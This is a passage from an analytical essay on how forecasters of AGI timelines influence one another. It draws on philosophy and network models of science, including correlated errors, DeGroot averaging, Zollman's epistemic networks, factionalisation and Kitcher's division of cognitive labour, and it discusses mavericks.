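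But this probably underestimates *r*, because most people's distributions stretch much further on the late side than the early side. A commenter pointed out that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution for superintelligence ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th. If a typical leader's error for AGI is ten years instead of 4.4, *r* is about 0.86 and the 59 leaders' forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. These estimates are rough. Part of the shared error comes from unforeseeable events, so a high *r* doesn't show that the leaders copied each other.

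The effective number of forecasts also affects how much weight a newcomer should give her own view. Suppose her forecast is as accurate as any one of the 91 and its error is uncorrelated with theirs. She should give it about 1% of the weight if the errors of the 91 are independent of one another, but about 24% if they have a correlation of 0.3.

### Does agreement among dependent people count as evidence?

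The formulas assume that a merely copied opinion adds nothing to the original. Philosophers have disagreed about this, but Thomas Kelly and Adam Elga both think extra opinions count only so far as they are independent. The two differ on how far to move towards a peer who disagrees. Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and Elga regarded the point about independence as uncontroversial.

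Jennifer Lackey challenged the rule that dependent opinions add nothing in 2013. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains her argument with two students in a logic exam (he is a philosopher, not the Matthew Barnett who argued for later AI dates). Chad copies Beth's answer. If he checks it first, or checks that Beth is good at logic, his agreement gives an outsider some extra reason to trust it. If he copies blindly, he would have copied any answer, however bad, so he isn't Beth's equal as a reasoner and his opinion carries no weight anyway. Lackey concludes that a separate rule about dependence is unnecessary.

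Barnett replies with an example about guessing the sex of chickens. Millions of people judge by how a chicken struts, and one woman, Dawn, judges by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should be 50% confident that it is female, because the millions are relying on one method. They are as reasonable as Dawn, and they may all have discovered the method separately, so Lackey's explanation doesn't work here, and neither does any other that requires people to have influenced each other.

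The same can happen with AI timelines when people extrapolate METR's graph. A hundred people who choose the same growth rate and the same threshold will get the same date without consulting each other, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single extrapolation.

Barnett's own test is whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement in advance. If knowing Beth's opinion would have made the outsider certain of Chad's, then Chad's adds nothing. People with independent opinions can still agree often, because reliable people tend to reach the right answer. So Beth's and Chad's opinions count as independent if learning hers would not change the chance that he shares it, both when we assume her answer is true and when we assume it is false.

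If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, Beth's answer alone deserves 83% confidence. Chad's agreement adds nothing if he always copies her, but raises that confidence to 25/26, or 96%, if he works independently. Barnett also considers a Chad who copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake in it. If he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, his agreement raises the confidence to 10/11, or 91%. Someone who works through a published timeline model may be checking it in the same way, and how much her agreement adds depends on how likely she was to find a mistake.

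Agreement can also be stronger evidence when forecasters' errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. Barnett imagines two reliable contrarians, or two people with complementary skills, who almost never make the same mistake. In the formula for the effective number, a correlation of −0.5 makes two forecasters count as four independent ones. If a person who trusts benchmarks and a person who distrusts them chose the same date, their agreement might deserve extra weight.

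Forecasters can give different dates without having thought independently. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but his answer adds no information for someone who already knows Beth's. Someone who takes a forecaster's date and moves it by a year or two on a whim makes the community look more diverse without adding information. The same goes for someone who reports the average of several forecasts to a listener who has already seen them.

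When an argument persuades someone, Barnett asks how likely that person would have been to accept a bad one. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 in February 2025 after holding 2027 since December 2022, which suggests that he didn't change it for every argument he heard. His agreement with Lifland and Jurkovic is therefore some evidence for their view. He also suspected that his own intuitions had made him receptive, because he had noticed a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He therefore had some evidence of his own, though other forecasters could see the slowdown too.

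Lackey's strongest case for timelines is the person who copies an expert only after assessing them. If many of the people who named Cotra in Clarke's survey had each concluded independently that she was the best forecaster, their choices would be evidence about her. Barnett accepts this, but says the evidence comes from their favourable judgements, not from their repeating her date. If Chad judged Beth reliable but then missed the exam through illness, an outsider would have just as much reason to trust her answer as if he had copied it.

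Other people's approval of an expert can raise confidence in her forecast only up to her own accuracy. Suppose a listener thinks an expert is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin flip. When she says that AGI will arrive by 2035, the listener should be 65% confident that it will. Three people then investigate her separately, each with a 70% chance of judging her correctly, and all three approve. The odds that she is good rise to about 13 to 1, and the listener should now be 78% confident in her forecast. More approvals would bring this closer to 80% but never above it, because even a good expert is right only 80% of the time. Treating the three as separate forecasters of AGI would raise the listener's confidence well above 80%.

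People's judgements about which expert to trust also have to be independent. In one of Clarke's model answers, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought hardest about the question. A thousand people could apply that test separately and all choose Cotra. Their agreement would be good evidence that she had published a long and careful report, but much weaker evidence that her date was right, because they would probably have chosen her even if it had been wrong.

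## How who talks to whom affects when a group settles

People who forecast AI timelines revise their dates after talking to one another, then talk to others who have also revised theirs. Who listens to whom affects how much of the group's evidence ends up in the shared view and how soon the group stops looking for more evidence.

### Repeated averaging

Morris DeGroot described a simple version of this process in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each member of a group starts with an opinion, such as a year for AGI. She gives a fixed weight to each person she listens to, including herself, and the weights add up to one. In every round, she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of theirs and her own. If opinions can travel from anyone to anyone else, directly or through other people, and everyone gives herself some weight, the group eventually agrees.

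The date the group agrees on is a weighted average of its members' starting dates. A person's weight in that average is her influence. It equals the sum of the influences of everyone who listens to her, including herself, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied when a large group gets the right answer this way. In their model, people start with independent estimates that are right on average. As the group grows, its agreed estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

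A community with one famous forecaster, a hub, can fail this condition. Suppose each follower puts half her weight on the hub and half on herself. The hub puts half his weight on himself and divides the other half evenly among the followers. If the hub's influence is *h*, the followers together have 1 − *h*, and the rule gives:

*h* = ½*h* + ½(1 − *h*)

So *h* is ½. Because the equation doesn't include the number of followers, he has half the influence whether ten people follow him or ten thousand.

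If the hub starts at 2030 and the followers average 2040, the group will settle on 2035. The hub's forecast and the followers' average both reach 2035 in one round, and after that each remaining follower closes half of the gap to 2035 each round. A follower who starts at 2060 moves to 2045, then 2040, then the middle of 2037.

If everyone's starting date is typically off by ten years and the errors are unrelated, the hub's error alone leaves the group typically off by five years, because the hub's date makes up half of the group's answer. Adding followers can't reduce that, so the group is never more accurate than an average of four independent forecasts. A plain average of 100 such dates would typically be off by one year.

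A hub who knew much more than his followers could deserve half the influence. If his error were typically one year and each follower's were ten, he would deserve half the weight in a group with 100 followers and about 1% in a group with 10,000.

The hub can have this much influence even if nobody defers to him heavily. If followers put a share *a* of their weight on the hub, and he puts a share *b* of his on them, his influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When both shares are a tenth, his influence is still half, although the group takes longer to agree. If followers put half their weight on him and he puts a tenth of his on them, his influence is five sixths. If they still put half their weight on him but he put all of his on them, it would be a third. The same formula gives the joint influence of several leading forecasters who mostly listen to each other.

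People in DeGroot's model count evidence twice. In the second round, a follower treats the hub's forecast of 2035 as new information, although that forecast already includes her own starting date. The model also has no new evidence arriving after the first round, while people who forecast AI get some every month.

### Experiments with shared guesses

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested what happens when real people see each other's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Participants answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

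When participants saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. As the range narrowed, the correct answer often ended up near its edge or outside it. Participants also became more confident.

Simon Farrell reanalysed the data the same year and pointed out that the individual participants had become more accurate. Both findings can be true, because the average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their answers. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 130 and 140. Their average, 120, has a squared error of 400, and the variance is about 467, so the members' average squared error is about 867. If they all move to 120, the members' average squared error falls to 400, but the group's average is as wrong as before. Anyone who then sees three people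 agreeing on 120 no longer has the spread of their answers as a sign that the average might be wrong.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the effect of social influence depends on the network. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Each person gave a first estimate alone and then revised it twice. In 13 groups, everyone saw the average estimate of four other members. In another 13, one central member saw the average of the others' estimates, and the others saw the central member's estimate. In the other eight, people saw no one else's estimates.

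In the groups without a centre, the average estimate became more accurate even as people's answers became more alike. This happened because people whose first estimates were better tended to revise less. In the earlier example, suppose the person who guessed 90 keeps 80% of her weight on her own guess, while the other two keep 50% on theirs. If each person puts the remaining weight on the average of the other two guesses, the guesses become 99, 122.5 and 125. The average moves from 120 to 115.5, closer to the truth. If all three had kept 50%, it would have stayed at 120.

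In the groups with a central person, the average moved towards that person's first guess, so it became more accurate only when that guess pulled it towards the correct answer.

It is unclear whether better AI forecasters also revise their forecasts less. Participants in these experiments knew something about the answer, and their confidence reflected how much they knew. An AI forecaster may stick to a date because she has good evidence for it, because she has published it, or because she is stubborn. AI forecasters' errors are also correlated before they first compare dates.

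### When a group stops testing the better option

In DeGroot's model, people only exchange opinions. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, models researchers who also have to produce their evidence, and whose beliefs determine what they test. Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

It works like this:

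1. A group chooses between an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is best.
3. Only people who use the new treatment learn anything, because everyone already knows how well the old one works.
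4. Each researcher sees her own results and those of the people she has links to, and updates her probability by Bayes' rule.
5. The process ends when everyone has given up the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

For example, four researchers might give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. The two above 50% try it. It is better, but by bad luck both get results that are 1.5 times as likely if it is worse than if it is better. Once all four see both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody tries the treatment again or discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given it a 56% chance and run another test. Two such unlucky results occur together 16% of the time.

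Zollman simulated groups choosing between treatments in three networks. In a cycle, each person is linked to two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone is linked to everyone. Across 10,000 runs for each group, the cycle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network settled much faster than the other two. In sparse networks, unlucky results mislead only a few people, and others keep testing, but good results take longer to spread.

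Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people. Among groups of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of the network. How unequally the links were distributed did not predict success. The wheel does worse than the cycle because it has more links, and the complete network does worst although nobody in it is more central than anyone else. Golub and Jackson's hub instead does harm because his starting error gets too much weight. Removing the hub would fix their problem, but it wouldn't fix Zollman's if people then talked to everyone directly.

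Zollman published a second version in 2010, in which researchers are uncertain about both options. He illustrated it with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but his stain did not show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers stopped looking for bacteria and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that these bacteria cause most ulcers. Zollman thought that each researcher who believed Palmer had behaved reasonably, but that the field would have done better if fewer of them had read his study or found it convincing.

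This suggests two remedies: fewer links between researchers, or more stubborn researchers, whose opinions take more evidence to move. If someone's initial opinion counts as much as eight earlier trials, half of them successful, then 8 successes in 12 new trials raise her estimate of the success rate from 50% to 60%. If it counts as much as 100 earlier trials, the same results raise it only to about 52%. In groups of seven, the cycle was still more reliable than the complete network when opinions were moderately firm. When Zollman made opinions very firm, the complete network became the most reliable, because people kept testing both options long enough for everyone's results to accumulate.

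Using both remedies at once did harm because, in a sparse network of very stubborn people, too little evidence reached each person to change her mind. Many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs a period of disagreement that eventually ends, which he called "transient diversity". *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to other ways of delaying agreement, including garbled messages. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same mechanisms can also slow a community's agreement on a theory that works.

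### How narrow the effect is

Zollman thought that the order of the three networks stayed the same no matter how much better one option was. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran his model with many more settings and found that the advantage of the sparse network mostly disappeared.

In Zollman's model, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. A researcher's round of trials therefore favours the worse option about 46% of the time. That falls to about 5% if the better option succeeds 52.5% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, in groups of ten, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

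The difference also mostly disappears in larger groups, because they gather more data. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. A sparse network therefore helps only when the group is small, each round brings little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network doing better than the sparse one in this model, but they became less confident that real communities show the effect.

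They also thought it odd to share less data when data are scarce. They preferred having people keep investigating both options, or setting stricter standards for how much data a conclusion needs, because everyone can then use all the evidence. A 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. Its agents usually choose whichever option has done better so far, but sometimes try the other one. Agents in the cycle do better than those in the complete network when they rarely try the other option, but worse when they try it often. Both differences shrink as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

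Openness also did well in a model built on different assumptions, *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018). In it, scientists explore the arguments for rival theories, discover objections and look for replies, and reading other people's findings takes them time. Even so, groups that shared more did at least as well as groups that shared less, and groups that shared nothing did worst. Groups whose members all worked on the same theory were less successful if they hid objections to it. But Borg and colleagues counted a run as a success if no theory had more people working on it than the best one, while Zollman required everyone to agree on the best option. Their results may differ partly because they defined success differently.

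A newer question is what people should pass on to each other. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, compare two kinds of simulated scientist: a "monist", who adjusts a single set of estimates, and a "pluralist", who has separate estimates under each rival theory and a probability for each theory. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute between the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and so should get lighter, and the newer theory that they take up oxygen and get heavier.

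In one simulation, eight pluralists saw only how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and eight saw only how its mass changed. The mass increased, as the oxygen theory predicts. When the two groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the first group went on favouring phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups came to favour oxygen. In another simulation, four agents had clear evidence for oxygen and twenty had only weak evidence. The twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory only if the agents shared which theory they favoured.

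Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models probably need pluralist agents. They acknowledge that their simulations don't test whether a group benefits from continuing to pursue an unpopular theory, because their agents receive both theories at the start and never choose an experiment. Zollman's agents choose their experiments and exchange raw results, so the new paper doesn't show that his conclusions would change.

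Two forecasters can average their dates for advanced AI and agree on 2032 even though one expects steady progress from larger models and the other expects a sudden breakthrough. If they exchange only dates, neither learns that they disagree about the cause. Telling each other which explanation they favour would reveal the disagreement, but each could then defer to the other's explanation. In the simulation, sharing verdicts helped because the four well-informed agents were right. Had misleading evidence convinced them of phlogiston, the same messages would presumably have spread the error.

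### Splitting into factions

In the models so far, people end up agreeing because they give the same credit to everyone they hear from. But people often put more trust in those who already agree with them. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause showed in 2002 how this can divide a group that would otherwise agree. In their model, people average only the opinions close enough to their own.

Suppose five people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2045 and 2047, and in each round everyone averages her date with those within ten years of it. After one round, the first three agree on 2030 and the other two on 2046, and the two groups are then too far apart to influence each other. If a sixth person starts at 2038, she is within ten years of everyone, and after three rounds all six agree on about 2036. Losing one person with a middling view can therefore split a group.

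That example is a poor model of a scientific dispute because nobody in it gathers evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, add mistrust to Zollman's model. Everyone sees everyone's results, but the more two people disagree, the less each trusts the other's evidence. Their earlier work had shown that this can produce lasting polarisation, even though everyone wants the truth.

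Suppose Olga gives fast AI progress an 80% chance and Pavel gives it 20%. Olga reports a result that would occur 80% of the time if progress is fast and 20% of the time if it isn't. If Pavel trusts her, he moves to 50%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that her report is no better than a coin flip, he moves only to about 32%. If he ignores her, he stays at 20%. In Zollman's model, someone like Pavel has also stopped testing the option he rejects, so only people he doesn't trust could correct him.

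Mistrust can also link unrelated opinions. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated agents who form beliefs on several subjects and trust each other more the more they agree overall. Two agents who agree on the first subject then learn more from each other about the second. The group divides into factions whose members share a set of opinions that no ideology connects. These agents also generally ended up with less accurate beliefs than agents who trusted everyone.

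It makes some sense to trust people who agree with you, because reaching answers you think are right is evidence of skill. But if you follow this rule, you never find out that your own answers were wrong.

Some features of the dispute over AI fit this pattern. Miller worried that people in AI safety dismiss critics such as Marcus, and titotal said that people who worry about AI's present harms go to different events. Mistrust may have caused these divisions, but people may equally have separated first, because of their jobs or interests, and learned to distrust each other afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to give the same evidence about AI progress to people who expect advanced AI early and people who expect it late, vary who appears to have reported it, and measure how much each person's forecast changes.

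### How well the models fit AI timelines

The community has many links, both online and in person. Anyone can read the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, so a written argument can reach almost everybody at once, as in a complete network. Both sites rank posts partly by readers' votes, and users who have collected more approval can cast stronger votes, so people with a good reputation have more say in what others see. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Constellation, another centre in the city, gives people from different AI safety organisations a shared place to work. Effective Altruism Global conferences encourage participants to spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings.

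Nobody seems to have published a map of who discusses timelines with whom, so any claim that the community resembles one of Zollman's networks is conjecture. The forums probably make it dense, and the 2022 survey, in which five people stood well above every other outside source, suggests that it also has hubs. A network can have both features, as in Bala and Goyal's work. They showed that people in an infinitely long line who see only their neighbours' results will always find the better option, but that this is no longer guaranteed after adding a "royal family" whose results everyone sees.

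Contacts also change over time. In *Temporal Network Epistemology*, Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022) ran Zollman's model on a network built from 110 days of recorded social interactions, in which links fade unless people renew them. Some groups lost touch with each other and settled on different answers, and sometimes they agreed only after the contacts between people changed. A conference might help two offices that rarely speak to reach agreement in this way. But Zollman (2012) found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* that more contact doesn't always help.

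Zollman's model differs most from AI forecasting in where the evidence comes from. In the model, the group gets stuck because nobody tests the better option any more. Zollman notes that people who merely observe evidence would escape this problem, because the evidence would reach them whatever they believed. AI forecasters are mostly observers, since AI companies release models and researchers test them whether or not the forecasters expected progress. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, surprised METR's own staff. A community that settles on the wrong date should therefore get chances to correct it.

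Beliefs affect which questions people study. Someone who thinks AGI depends mainly on automating software research will measure how well AI writes code, while someone who thinks it depends on factories, robots or chip supply will collect other data. If nearly everyone takes the first view, a problem with it could go unnoticed because few people are collecting the data that would reveal it. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of it in AI forecasting, and the AI Futures Project's move beyond time horizons to other methods is mild evidence against it.

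Zollman's model fits decisions about projects better than it fits forecasts. A researcher who expects AGI by 2028 has little reason to begin work that would pay off in 2036. If the whole community shares her date, nobody begins that work. Researchers would learn whether the date was right as new AI models arrived, but they wouldn't learn whether the work would have succeeded.

The conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues identified probably hold for such projects. Few people work on each one, results are scarce, and it is often hard to tell which of two approaches is doing better, so early agreement is more likely to do harm. This doesn't mean that people should talk less. The cycle of 100 people took about a hundred times as many rounds as the complete network, which is too slow for a community that may have only a few years. Secrecy can also keep information from outsiders, as when a private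 talk in 2018 apparently left them with only the later public dates. People who keep working on unpopular possibilities and publish what they find would preserve variety without hiding evidence.

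## How a group divides its research effort and what mavericks contribute

When the members of a community expect AGI at about the same time and for about the same reasons, the community needs some people to work on the possibility that it is wrong. But if everyone sensibly chooses the approach that looks best, nobody works on the others. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes this as a conflict between what is reasonable for one scientist and what is good for a scientific community.

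He imagined that in 1787 a single experiment by Lavoisier shifted the balance of evidence from 51–49 in favor of the phlogiston theory to 51–49 in favor of its rival. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched at once. Someone in charge of chemistry would have preferred a few of them to be slower to recognize which theory was ahead.

### Ten researchers and two methods

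Suppose ten researchers can each choose method A or method B, and whether A can work has no bearing on whether B can. If *n* of them use A, the chance that it succeeds is 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ). With one researcher, A has a 35% chance of success, and with two it has 52.5%. The chance can't exceed 70%, because there is a 30% chance that A can't work at all. The formula for B has 0.4 in place of 0.7.

| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
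|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 9 and 1 | 70% | 20% | 76% |
| 7 and 3 | 69% | 35% | 80% |
| 6 and 4 | 69% | 38% | 81% |
| 5 and 5 | 68% | 39% | 80% |

The group does best with four people on B, even though everyone agrees that A is the better method. The tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the group's chance of success, while the first person on B adds about six points. Even if B could never have more than a 5% chance, the group would do slightly better with two people on it. A very small group, though, does better if everyone uses the same method. Two researchers have a 52.5% chance if both use A and 48% if they split up.

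The gain also depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If B could work only in cases where A could work too, the 6–4 split would give 69.5%, slightly worse than putting everyone on A. As before, the problem is correlated errors, since a second method adds little if it shares its assumptions with the first.

Kitcher assumed that people can recognise a correct answer when they see one. That is reasonable for his example, the structure of a molecule, but not for AI timelines, because every timeline method produces a date whether or not it works. A timeline method succeeds if its forecast is close enough to the truth to plan by, arrives early enough to be useful, and can be told apart from the forecasts that failed. Suppose method A gives 2028 and method B gives 2040. If the group always believes A when the two conflict, its chance of holding the right date is 69%, and the four people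 working on B contribute nothing.

Short-range predictions can help a group choose between methods before AGI arrives. For instance, METR's report on Anthropic described a speed-up so large that it was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, and this counted against the model.

The time available matters as well. Kitcher considered two rival theories, one of which is true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false, so the expected gain is (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If the community splits, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability *p*. Splitting is better when:

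*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁

Suppose the two theories are that automated AI research will bring AGI within a few years, and that something else will hold it back for decades. If *p* is 0.5, *u*₁ is 10 and *u*₂ is 6, splitting is worth 3. When the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, concentrating is worth 1, so the community should split. At 80% and 20%, concentrating is worth 6, so the community should concentrate. Having less time to act on a settled answer lowers *u*₂ and weakens the case for splitting.

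### How credit can spread people out

Researchers can split between methods even if none of them misjudges the evidence. Suppose that each method that works earns a prize, and that everyone using it is equally likely to win that prize. If all ten researchers use A, each has a 7% chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 20% chance, so somebody moves, and others follow until seven people use A and three use B. Each person on A then has a 9.9% chance and would have 9.4% on B, so nobody on A wants to switch, and nobody on B does either. The group has an 80% chance that at least one method works, almost as high as with the best split.

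The people who moved to B still think A is the better method, but they moved because fewer people were competing for B's prize. Kitcher found that when methods respond quickly to effort, as these do, prize-seekers spread out roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. He remarked that "the thirst for fame and fortune" might therefore serve a community better than a pure concern for truth.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to scientists' custom of giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to people close behind. He explained this rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

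Credit doesn't always lead researchers to divide their effort well. If a method needs several people before it has any chance of success, a researcher who switches to it alone gets no credit, so everyone may stay with their current method. Kitcher suggested that laboratories can solve this, because a director who changes methods brings the students along. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding only the first discoverer also discourages people from replicating studies. Timeline models need checking too, but a new date probably earns its author more attention than a correction to someone else's model.

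A forecaster gains more reputation from being right alone than from being right along with everyone else, so the desire for credit should encourage some people to leave the popular methods. But credit for a correct date may take years to arrive, while an extreme date can attract attention at once. Meanwhile, jobs, grants and friendships may reward agreement, as Yudkowsky said of Open Philanthropy's staff. Nobody has measured which of these incentives is strongest in AI forecasting.

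### Followers and mavericks

Researchers competing for a prize leave a crowded method when their odds of winning are better elsewhere, whereas mavericks make a policy of avoiding approaches that others have taken. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated what mavericks contribute to a research community.

Their simulated scientists move around a grid of 10,201 squares, each standing for one approach to a topic. Two hills on the grid mark the approaches that lead to important results. The scientists start on flat ground and can't see the hills. Each round, a follower moves to the best neighbouring square that somebody has already visited, if it is better than her own. A maverick looks for neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and backs away if she starts going downhill. A third type, the control, ignores everyone else.

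Ten mavericks found both hilltops in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but those runs took an average of about 6,100 rounds. Ten followers never found both. Mavericks also seemed to help followers. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that when followers get stuck, mavericks lead them out. They recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks because they thought maverick research costs more, since mavericks can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment. They did not include those costs in the simulation.

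Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the program. The follower's rule should have compared squares with "greater than" but used "greater than or equal to". A lone follower on flat ground therefore moved back and forth between two squares forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both hilltops in 99% of runs, after about 250 rounds on average.

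When Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule, mavericks no longer helped followers explore. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% after 50 mavericks joined. The whole group still explored more, but only because of what the mavericks explored themselves. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original results can be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes to the scientists' rules can matter a lot.

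Alexander and colleagues also separated two meanings of dividing intellectual work. Scientists may work on different projects, or they may choose projects in different ways. The first doesn't require the second, since Kitcher's prize-seekers all reason the same way and still spread out. The three critics accept that spreading out has benefits, but they deny that the simulation gave a reason to want a mixture of followers and mavericks.

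Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, noticed that even in the original results, groups made up entirely of mavericks did best. She blamed the followers' rule, which made them repeat finished work. In her model, followers work close to earlier discoveries without duplicating them, as John Hicks did when he helped to turn John Maynard Keynes's new economic theory into formal models. A mixture of followers and mavericks then does help, but only if scientists can change topics fairly easily and know enough about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed.

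Pöyhönen (2016) adds in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that learning from others and searching in varied ways help only when the problem is hard enough. AI forecasting surely meets that condition, but it is less clear that it meets Thoma's. Anyone could change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, but outsiders would find it harder to extend work based on AI companies' internal records. People who dismiss a critic without reading him can't use his methods either, even if they are good.

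A team may do better if its members take different approaches. In simulations by Borg and colleagues, teams that shared nothing with one another succeeded much more often when their members worked on different theories than when they all worked on the same one. If AI safety offices keep to themselves, each probably needs its own dissenters.

### Methods and dissenters in AI forecasting

People have forecast AGI in several quite different ways, and each could mislead for its own reasons.

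| Method | Who has used it | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how much computation AGI needs | Cotra | Brains and evolution may be poor guides |
| Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do | AI Futures Project, with METR's data | Test tasks may not resemble ordinary work |
| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers | Kokotajlo | Programmers may overestimate the help they get |
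| Extrapolating AI companies' revenue | AI Futures Project | Customers may buy AI that can't replace experts |
| Counting how long people have tried to build AGI | Davidson | It mostly leaves out how well current AI works |
| Examining records of AI use at work | Naam | Workers may not yet give AI the longest tasks it can do |

Nobody has counted how many people work on each method. Three of the six rows belong to one small group of forecasters. That group has spread its effort over several methods, as Kitcher recommends, but a mistaken assumption shared by its members could still affect all its results.

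Mavericks are forecasters who use unusual methods, whatever dates they arrive at. Extrapolating METR's graph with an unusual growth rate gives an unusual date by the usual method. Building a new method that gives the usual date adds more, because the new method could have given a different one.

Kokotajlo is the best-known person to have held to an early date for advanced AI. His dissent from Cotra's forecast of 2050 was useful before anyone knew whether it was correct, because he said which of her inputs he would change and why.

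Others, including Matthew Barnett and Gary Marcus, have kept to later dates while the community moved earlier. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected in 2025 that AI would automate all remote work around 2045. His forecasts had moved earlier since 2023, so he was responding to something besides his reputation.

Some dissent has been wrong. The five-year timelines of the 2017 "timelines scare" ended in 2022 without AGI, and Yudkowsky's earliest forecasts also failed. In 2021, Lifland arrived at a late date, partly by discounting the short timelines of people in AI safety, but he soon gave it up.

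A group can be right to include dissenters even when they usually fail, as in the worked case, where the people on method B fail more than 60% of the time. The history of science makes dissent look better than it is, because people remember the dissenters who won. Kitcher discusses Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1930s when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. Later geologists vindicated him. Kitcher also discusses Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Kitcher still thinks it was "no bad thing" that somebody gave the theory every last chance.

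Lifland's predictions for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were wrong but still useful. Because he had recorded them, he and others could see how far off they were and how much to adjust. A correct forecast can be nearly useless if almost nobody can explain the reasoning behind it, as with one that Gaensbauer kept hearing in 2018.

### Preparing for early and late dates

The same reasoning applies to practical work, such as AI safety research, new organisations and training programmes. Toby Ord argued in 2026 that because experts disagree so much, people should plan for a wide range of dates. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from three to a hundred years away. He wanted governments and universities to do more in case AI comes early, but suspected that people already working on AI risk might be betting on an early date when they should only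 be insuring against it.

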